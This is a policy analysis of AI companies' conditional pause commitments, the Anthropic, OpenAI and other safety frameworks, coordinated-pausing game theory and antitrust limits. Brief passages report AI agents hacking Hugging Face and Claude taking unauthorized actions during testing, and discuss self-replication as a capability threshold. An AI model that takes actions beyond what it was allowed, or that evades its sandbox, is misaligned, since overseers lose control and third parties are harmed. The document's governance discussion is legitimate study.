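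| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "Critical" capability in a tracked area of risk | "Halt further development" | Safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard | OpenAI may lower the required safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | A warning result showing risks that available mitigations may not cover | Google may put "deployment or further development on hold" | Adequate mitigations | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
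| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk | "Stop development" | Mitigations that bring the risk below the critical level | Dangers that other available models already create fall outside "uniquely" |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A running system that would materially raise the likelihood of a catastrophe | xAI may "temporarily fully shut down" the system | A more targeted response | xAI decides whether to act at all |

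OpenAI and Meta use the firmest wording, but only for the highest danger level in their frameworks. Below that level, both rely mainly on withholding release. Google and xAI say only what they may do, and xAI's clause covers a system already running, not one in training. All five companies signed the Seoul promise to halt development in the extreme case, but most wrote something weaker into their own frameworks.

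### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first major framework of this kind in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last, and required a higher level for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the pause commitment, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other developers did, although the policy allowed for loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe.

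In October 2024 Anthropic kept the promise but changed many of the rules around it. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. If a model could survive and copy itself without help, this now led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. A footnote also let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

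Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May, it narrowed the security standard for the next level so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Both changes can be defended on technical grounds, but a lower security standard is also easier to meet, and Anthropic had to meet it to continue training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the central promise, and still opened by describing a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures.

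Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this version the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Making a strong case for safety at each threshold is now among the recommendations, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

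Two narrower promises to delay replaced it, both limited to "highly capable" models. Under the first, Anthropic will delay work if it has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

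These promises don't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a pause is hardest and perhaps most needed. Amodei describes leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. The second promise lapses if even one rival falls short.

The definition of "highly capable" adds another limit, because a model qualifies only if it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. These two promises therefore do not oblige Anthropic to pause over a biological-weapons result alone. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The July 2026 revision also settled a disputed case: Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant.

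Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company's pause might leave the world less safe. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* relays a statement to Business Insider in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

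In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The critics' best point is that competition was already expected in 2023, and a promise to stop is only worth having if it holds when rivals do not stop. Anthropic's argument about the overall risk may still be correct, but the company could have raised it when it made the promise and gained credit for it.

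The new policy does add risk reports every three to six months and, in some cases, outside review of them. Anthropic also says in it that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the two promises don't cover, but outsiders can't hold the company to that.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains the best-known clause that relaxes a promise because of what a competitor does. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, after rigorously confirming the facts and meeting three further conditions:

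- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause affects pauses because a halt lasts until the required safeguards are in place. If OpenAI lowers the requirement, it can resume sooner.

The argument for such a clause rests on *marginal risk*, the risk a company adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a model that gives real help with a weapon, a second company prevents little by withholding a similar one, and the public loses the second model's benefits. The clause's conditions are also stricter than those in Google's framework, which states only that adoption may depend on the rest of the field.

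But the conditions allow a large drop. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could fall to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival, though its model would let through eight times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A third company could then compare itself with OpenAI's new level and lower its own safeguards, and standards could keep falling in this way.

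Two unsafe models are also usually worse than one, because they have different weaknesses and an attacker who fails with the first can try the second. The argument applies much better to misuse than to loss of control, because a rival's misbehaving agents don't make a company's own agents less dangerous.

Anthropic's 2024 footnote, like OpenAI's clause, set out how a rival's conduct could weaken a rule that applied by default. In the 2026 version, rivals' conduct or position determines whether the promise to delay applies at all. The difference matters most when a company knows little about its competitors. OpenAI must confirm what a rival did before changing its safeguards, so they stay in place when it is unsure, whereas under Anthropic's 2026 policy uncertainty usually means that no promise applies.

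### Delays that have happened

AI companies have long held back some releases. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it in stages, finishing that November. In the summer of 2025, it postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. It released that model in August. More recent examples are Mythos Preview and the OpenAI model whose rollout the company halted the day before the 2026 accord. All four decisions limited who could use a model but did not stop the company from training others.

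OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pause was longer but covered less, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. After three incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks.

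By the start of September, most of this training had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools, a more specific condition for resuming than most frameworks set. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin that it had used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where agents run. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

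These pauses are the closest known cases to a failed evaluation stopping training, but the companies were reacting to damage the models did while taking tests, not to a score that had crossed a published threshold. The central promise of a conditional pause is that a failed dangerous-capability evaluation will by itself stop a company from training a model, and there appears to be no public case of this happening. Companies may have stopped runs privately, or no result may yet have been bad enough by their own standards. The pauses do show that companies can stop part of their training at short notice and restart it, which weakens any claim that pausing is impractical.

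### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several restrictions that went beyond what the company's policy required. They differ in what they stop and how they end.

The first is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that the company was acting "proactively" and that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier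 model to address security*), but Amodei gave no measure of satisfactory progress.

Anthropic also halted the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026) led with this halt in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, while other reports led with the training delay, which is a separate measure. The release halt has the clearest exit condition of the November measures: it lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. The company imposed it in response to finding that these safeguards fell below the standard that more capable models require, but did not say what score would be good enough.

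In a related restriction, Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait ends after 14 days regardless of what the company learns in the meantime. Anthropic calls it an experiment, which leaves the company free to drop it. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models with significantly greater capabilities, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

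Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models for users to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This is probably as important as the delay, because the six weeks help only if people spend them on such projects.

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the November delay went further than his own programme. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, and added that American companies are seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, which suggests that the delay did not alarm investors, though other news may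 have contributed to the rise.

Some readers suspected that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. Outsiders could settle the question if Anthropic published its computing plans from before the decision and its actual computing use afterwards.

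Anthropic had not added any of these measures to its Responsible Scaling Policy by 2 December, although Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. For now, Anthropic can reverse them without breaking a promise. They are also evidence that a company may delay costly work without having committed to do so, which supports Anthropic's claim that it did not give up pauses when it dropped the unilateral promise.

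### From six weeks to two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated on 1 December that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It made this estimate by comparing two simulated futures in four steps.

1. In the first simulation, the company trains its next model on the original schedule, and the forecasters note when dangerous capabilities arrive. AI systems do part of the research, so better models speed up later progress.
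2. In the second, pretraining starts six weeks later and everything else continues. Lifland stresses that Anthropic did not stop research and development.
3. The forecasters note the new arrival date and subtract the old one. Most of the six weeks disappears at this point. Researchers go on improving their methods and existing models, and the January run can use what they learned since November. The new model is late, but it should also be better than the November version would have been.
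4. Nobody knows the true speed of AI research or how much AI adds to it, so the forecasters consider a wide range of assumptions and report the middle result.

Two to three days out of 42 is about 5 to 7 per cent. In the model, pretraining in effect accounts for a small part of progress over a few weeks, and research for nearly all the rest. If pretraining matters more than that, the true delay is longer, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

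The same forecasters expect much more from the 14-day wait, provided Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

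These figures are also medians with high uncertainty, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. The wait has more effect than a longer delay in pretraining because it recurs with each new model. Each generation starts helping to build the next one two weeks later, and the lost time adds up, whereas the pretraining delay happens only once and research continues during it.

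The estimate measures only postponement, but Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the weights better and improve the next model's alignment. If it succeeds, the model will be safer even if it arrives almost on schedule. Amodei and the forecasters are also measuring different things, since a six-week delay can erase a good part of a company's lead over a rival while barely changing the date at which AI becomes dangerous. For a company that wants to push that date back, the forecasts suggest that repeatedly limiting the use of new models for research would work better than starting training late once.

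## Getting competitors to pause together

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November 2026 without waiting for its rivals, but both promises to delay in its written policy depend on where its rivals stand. Companies are wary of promising to pause alone because the pause would hurt them and help their competitors.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies must each decide whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. Each company's payoff combines everything it values, including profit, market position and not causing a disaster.

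| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 each | Company 0, rival 4 |
| **Company continues** | Company 4, rival 0 | 2 each |

Both companies would rather pause together (3 each) than race (2 each). But each does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival continues. So both continue. This problem is known as a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a company that is certain its rival will pause gains by continuing.

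Now suppose the two companies agree to pause together, and a company that breaks the joint pause always gets caught and loses 2. Continuing is then worth 2 whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, the penalty reduces the payoff from 4 to 2. If the rival also continues, there is no joint pause to break, so neither is penalized and each gets 2. Pausing is worth 3*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the rival pauses. This is more than 2 when *p* is above two thirds, so a company should pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

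Real breaches may go unnoticed. If the chance of detection is *d* and the penalty is *F*, pausing is better when:

*p* > 2 / (1 + *dF*)

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Required confidence that the rival will pause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | Above 67% |
| 50% | 2 | No level is enough |
| 50% | 4 | Above 67% |
| 100% | 5 | Above 33% |

Verification raises *d*, the chance that cheating is detected, and penalties have no effect if cheating is never detected. Larger penalties can make up for patchy detection and reduce how much the companies need to trust each other. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying contractual penalties to revenue, so that they stay large relative to what a company could gain by cheating. They also suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power to a developer that ignored one.

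A conditional promise, "we will pause if you do", addresses the risk of getting 0. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading company, apparently Anthropic, as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The value of such a promise depends on how quickly a company can detect a rival's cheating. Suppose the companies receive the original payoffs every month during a ten-month pause, with no penalty for cheating. A company that keeps its word gets 30 if its rival does too. If it cheats from the start, it gets 24 if the rival notices and resumes after two months, but 34 if the rival takes seven months to notice. Fast detection can therefore make keeping the promise the better choice even without a penalty. This does not hold near a known end date, because a company that cheats only in the last two months gets 32.

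Larger groups need more trust. If a company has five rivals and one cheat is enough to spoil the pause, each rival must be about 92 per cent likely to keep its word for there to be a two-thirds chance that all five do.

The payoffs can also change with the evidence. Suppose a test result convinced both companies that a company that continued would lose 2 through accidents, whatever the other did. Continuing would then be worth only 2*p*, while pausing would still be worth 3*p*, so neither company would need a penalty to prefer pausing. This is a good reason to tell rivals about a dangerous result.

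### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed *coordinated pausing*, a five-step scheme in which one developer's failed evaluation would also stop work at other companies.

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and cancels or delays any scheduled runs. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and stops publishing related research that could help others reproduce the capability.
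3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who pause the same activities.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume only when the model reaches a safety threshold. This might be stricter than the threshold that started the pause, for example a harder and more varied set of tests.

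The third step changes the payoffs. A company that has promised to pause alone gets 0 if it finds a danger in its own model and its rivals continue, so it has a reason not to test too carefully. If its rivals must stop too, it gets 3. Alaga and Schuett add that companies would have a reason to share safety methods, because a rival's failed test would stop their own work.

But rivals may also press a company to keep quiet about a bad result that would halt the whole industry, and false alarms become much more disruptive. Suppose again that a test is right nine times out of ten and 5 per cent of models are dangerous. If six companies each tested four models a year, the test would flag three or four of the 24, and two or three of those would be safe. Requiring a second failure on an independent test before notifying everyone would reduce the number of industry-wide pauses to about one a year.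 Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold, partly because a coordinated pause is so intrusive.

### From public pressure to legal duty

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can make a company stop.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, under a contract | The developers together |
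| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start. Developers publish their evaluation results before releasing a model, and outside researchers press them to pause if the results look bad. This version needs no contract or law and can adapt quickly. But public attention fades, the debate may become political, and companies may not want to publish results that embarrass them. A company could also supply a dangerous model to a few private clients without the public hearing about it. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions.

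Developers could sign a pausing agreement, a contract with penalties and an independent arbitrator. But courts in many countries are reluctant to force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer might pay the penalty and continue if it expected to gain more by doing so. Rivals also have little commercial reason to sue each other over a safety pause and might quietly drop the agreement instead, especially if they feared that competition law prohibited it. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. Expelling a member would be easier than enforcing a contract, but it would be a mild punishment for a company about to take the lead.

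Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. One auditor would give every developer the same tests and thresholds, and could notify the others of a dangerous result without the companies talking to each other. In 2023 they thought that only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could fill this role. Developers may hesitate to let one organisation make judgements that could cost them billions. Some tests are also dangerous to run, because the auditor has to draw out the behaviour it is looking for.

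It may also be hard to keep a single auditor. Auditing is profitable, so other firms would enter the market, and developers could choose the most lenient. A developer ordered to pause might sue its auditor for lost profits. Alaga and Schuett allow for several auditors, but they acknowledge that the auditors would struggle to agree on a threshold and that a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

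A legal duty to pause changes the game more than the other versions do, though it would no longer be a voluntary commitment. A regulator can fine every company that continues, even if all of them do. In the two-company game, such a fine makes pausing the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will pause, so a company no longer needs to be two-thirds confident that it will. Elected governments would also take part in a decision that affects public safety. However, laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them. Regulators may be reluctant to enforce them, and legislators would have to define "frontier model" and "dangerous capabilities" in terms that won't become outdated. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses despite these problems.

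None of the shared commitments from 2023 to 2026 makes one company's failed test stop another company's work.

### Which models are similar enough

When one model fails, the other developers need to know which of their own models are similar enough that they should stop working on them. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data and computing power, but they leave the measure of similarity and the cut-off to later research. This is one of the largest gaps in the scheme, because a narrow definition of similarity would cover almost nothing besides the failed model and a broad one would stop the whole industry.

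Each of their criteria can give the wrong answer. Two models of the same size might differ greatly in their knowledge of biology if one company removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data. A small model trained on a large model's answers might have the same dangerous skill despite using a fraction of the computing power. Companies also keep their architectures and data secret, so to compare models they would have to reveal a good deal to each other or to someone they trusted.

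Comparing what the models can do would be simpler. The pause could at first cover every model above an agreed level of general capability, and a developer could then free its model by having it pass the test that the first model failed, run by an outside evaluator. A company that had removed the dangerous data could resume within weeks, which would reward it for the precaution. A model still in training might pass today but fail after another month, so the evaluator would have to retest it at set intervals and require a safety margin each time.

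This approach depends on the evaluator trying equally hard with each model. Otherwise a company could escape the pause because its model had performed badly in a hurried test.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement on the risks of automating AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that this automation might come soon and that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It said companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

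By 28 July, 1,134 AI staff had signed a statement asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026), and the number later rose to 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, and the signatories promised nothing on behalf of their companies. According to Fortune (2026), the tools for slowing down would have to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to every company at the same time.

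John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. Common knowledge can raise a company's estimate of *p*, the chance that its rival will pause. But the tools matter more than the signatures, because in the original game, with no penalty, even certainty that its rival will pause isn't enough to make a company pause.

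Amodei published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that current models give them a great deal to study. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
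2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei divided the third step into levels of difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Agreeing on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

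The other company heads responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Musk's company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In his full post, which Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*, he said OpenAI would also commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access. That evening Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work "but the direction is correct".

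President Trump was much less enthusiastic when reporters asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes his reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. But he also said "we could put guardrails".

| Who | Endorsed | Committed to at the time |
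|---|---|---|
| 1,171 employees | An international effort to develop tools for pacing | Nothing |
| Amodei, Anthropic | All three steps | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing the frontier | Embedded evaluators |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's position, without details | Nothing |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan | Nothing |
| President Trump | Keeping the American lead, possibly with guardrails | Nothing |

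The only commitments were therefore to let outsiders in, which would help with detection. Nobody promised to pause, to join a rival's pause or to pay a penalty. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen, so the endorsements may have been partly tactical. They still showed each company head that several rivals were willing to support a slowdown in public.

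The 2026 accord, which Amodei and Musk signed on 29 September, did not include the second step's limits on progress. Basu summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". In November, Amodei turned to legislation and included both a speed limit on self-improvement and pacing among his five principles. Legislation was probably the more realistic route, given how little the companies had promised each other.

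### Developers outside the agreement

A company that hasn't signed can keep working while the signatories pause. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a single developer who doesn't take part might cause severe harm. They expect some public pressure on outsiders once the public learns that others have found a danger and stopped, but that pressure would work best on companies that depend on their reputation in the same countries as the signatories.

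The signatories' lead over outsiders limits how long they can pause. If they are nine months ahead, three joint pauses of three months each use up the whole lead, unless outsiders also slow down. A national law can extend the commitment to the remaining companies in that country, but the signatories need an international agreement or some other way to slow developers abroad.

Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up were overblown, for three reasons: pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. The third reason is much weaker now that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete directly in that market, but the other two still have some force.

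Amodei accepts that a slowdown among democracies can last only as long as the American lead. He wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so his second step could not provide that much time unless something else slowed China. In *2028 AI leadership*, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to China.

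Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead would last, and therefore probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. In that case, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. If he is right about the time needed, a pause among American companies can help start negotiations but can't replace them.

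China may see such a pause as a move against it rather than an invitation to join. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". The suspicion is understandable when the same people ask for both a joint slowdown and tighter limits on China's chips. Chip controls protect the American lead during a pause, but they make it harder to persuade China that the pause is about safety.

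Users can keep running and modifying an open model during a pause. Alaga and Schuett would therefore require participants not to publish the weights of frontier models, though they see value in open models below the frontier. Companies whose business depends on open models might refuse to join. Even if an open model already has the dangerous capability, a pause can still delay stronger models.

### Whether a pause protects the leaders

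Some critics suspect that the leading companies want a pause because they are ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning the race. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf concludes that the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. A pause could favour the leaders, who would keep earning money from released models while challengers waited to launch theirs.

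An archived X post in The Code that speaks for Anthropic replies that the company tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. It cites California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Under Anthropic's preferred version of the July proposal, the best models would advance more slowly, while those catching up would face no limit. That answers much of the objection, since a leader's advantage would shrink. But the rule would also bring more companies to the frontier, and each one would make a joint pause harder to maintain.

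Alaga and Schuett identify a more direct abuse, in which a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back rivals. They recommend transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers, because faking a dangerous result would probably involve several teams. This abuse is also less attractive because the developer whose model failed must pause too.

The newsletter The AI Daily Brief found merit in another criticism of the July statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could theoretically stop themselves. David Sacks made the same point in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeals would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. The companies' best reply is that a company that pauses alone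 gets the 0 in the game. The writer Stephen Downes, in a commentary on Amodei's essay, relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but it doesn't excuse companies from steps that require little sacrifice or that they can take alone. Altman himself said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

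### Preventing a burst when the pause ends

Progress can accumulate during a pause and lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. If a company's computing power doubles during the pause and its methods become twice as efficient, its first new model could use the equivalent of four times the computing power of its last one. Without the pause, the company might have trained an intermediate model and learned from its faults. Alaga and Schuett warn that such a jump could leave regulators unprepared, so they propose restricting capabilities research as well as deployment.

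That restriction is hard to enforce, because researchers can work out ideas without large computers and some safety research also improves capabilities. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause and setting a maximum acceptable gain in capability. A gradual restart would also help. In the example, companies could first train models with twice the old effective computing power, test them, and move to four times only if the results were acceptable.

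The companies also need to agree on who may restart first. Without such a rule, Alaga and Schuett expect other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed. Once one resumes, the rest risk being left with 0, and the race starts again whether or not anyone has fixed the original problem. If an auditor allowed all of them to begin the first stage on the same day, they would have much less reason to end their pause early, although a developer whose model still failed the tests would have to wait.

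## Whether competition law allows joint commitments

A joint pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it firmly, notify each other of failed tests and penalise any company that cheats. Under American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, those features also help to prove an illegal agreement. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Felstead (2026) concludes that a company's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause.

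### Agreements between competitors to produce less

Suppose the only three bakeries in a town agree to each bake a third less bread. Bread becomes scarce, prices rise and customers have no other bakery to buy from. If AI companies agreed to release better models less often, subscribers would similarly get less for the same fee, and no rival could attract them by releasing models sooner.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*. They weigh how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition, and ask whether a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits.

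A few kinds of agreement, mainly those between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means the court does not consider justifications for them. A company could therefore lose a per se case even with excellent evidence that its pause had prevented a disaster. But Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not breach it.

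Customers who overpay because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss. If 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month, and a six-month pause made the service 5 per cent less valuable than it would have been without the pause, they would have lost $60 million and could claim $180 million. They could collect all of it from one company, which would have no right to make the other companies in the agreement contribute. Felstead notes that state attorneys general can also bring cases, whatever federal officials decide.

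### How the law applies to each promise

A company that tells a government about its model's dangers makes no agreement with a competitor, so it runs little antitrust risk unless officials pass its plans to another company. When companies exchange information directly, courts generally apply the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits, and the result depends heavily on what the companies share. A warning that a certain prompt defeats a safety filter helps rivals fix their own filters and reveals almost nothing about prices or products. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US antitrust law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

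Release dates, prices and training plans are much riskier to share, because rivals who know them can slow down without fear of falling behind. A message such as "our model failed its biology test, so we have stopped training it" is a difficult case, because it is both a safety warning and news of a product delay. A company could reduce the risk by sharing the test result but not its plans.

A joint minimum for safety spending restricts how companies use their resources, not directly what they sell, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. A minimum of 5 per cent of research computing would barely affect products, but a minimum of one-third might force companies to cut capability research. A joint cap on capability research would come close to an agreement to limit output.

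Each company must also remain free to spend more than the minimum. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. AI companies would risk a similar case if they treated the safety minimum as a maximum. A common research fund is easier to defend. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the participants notify both agencies.

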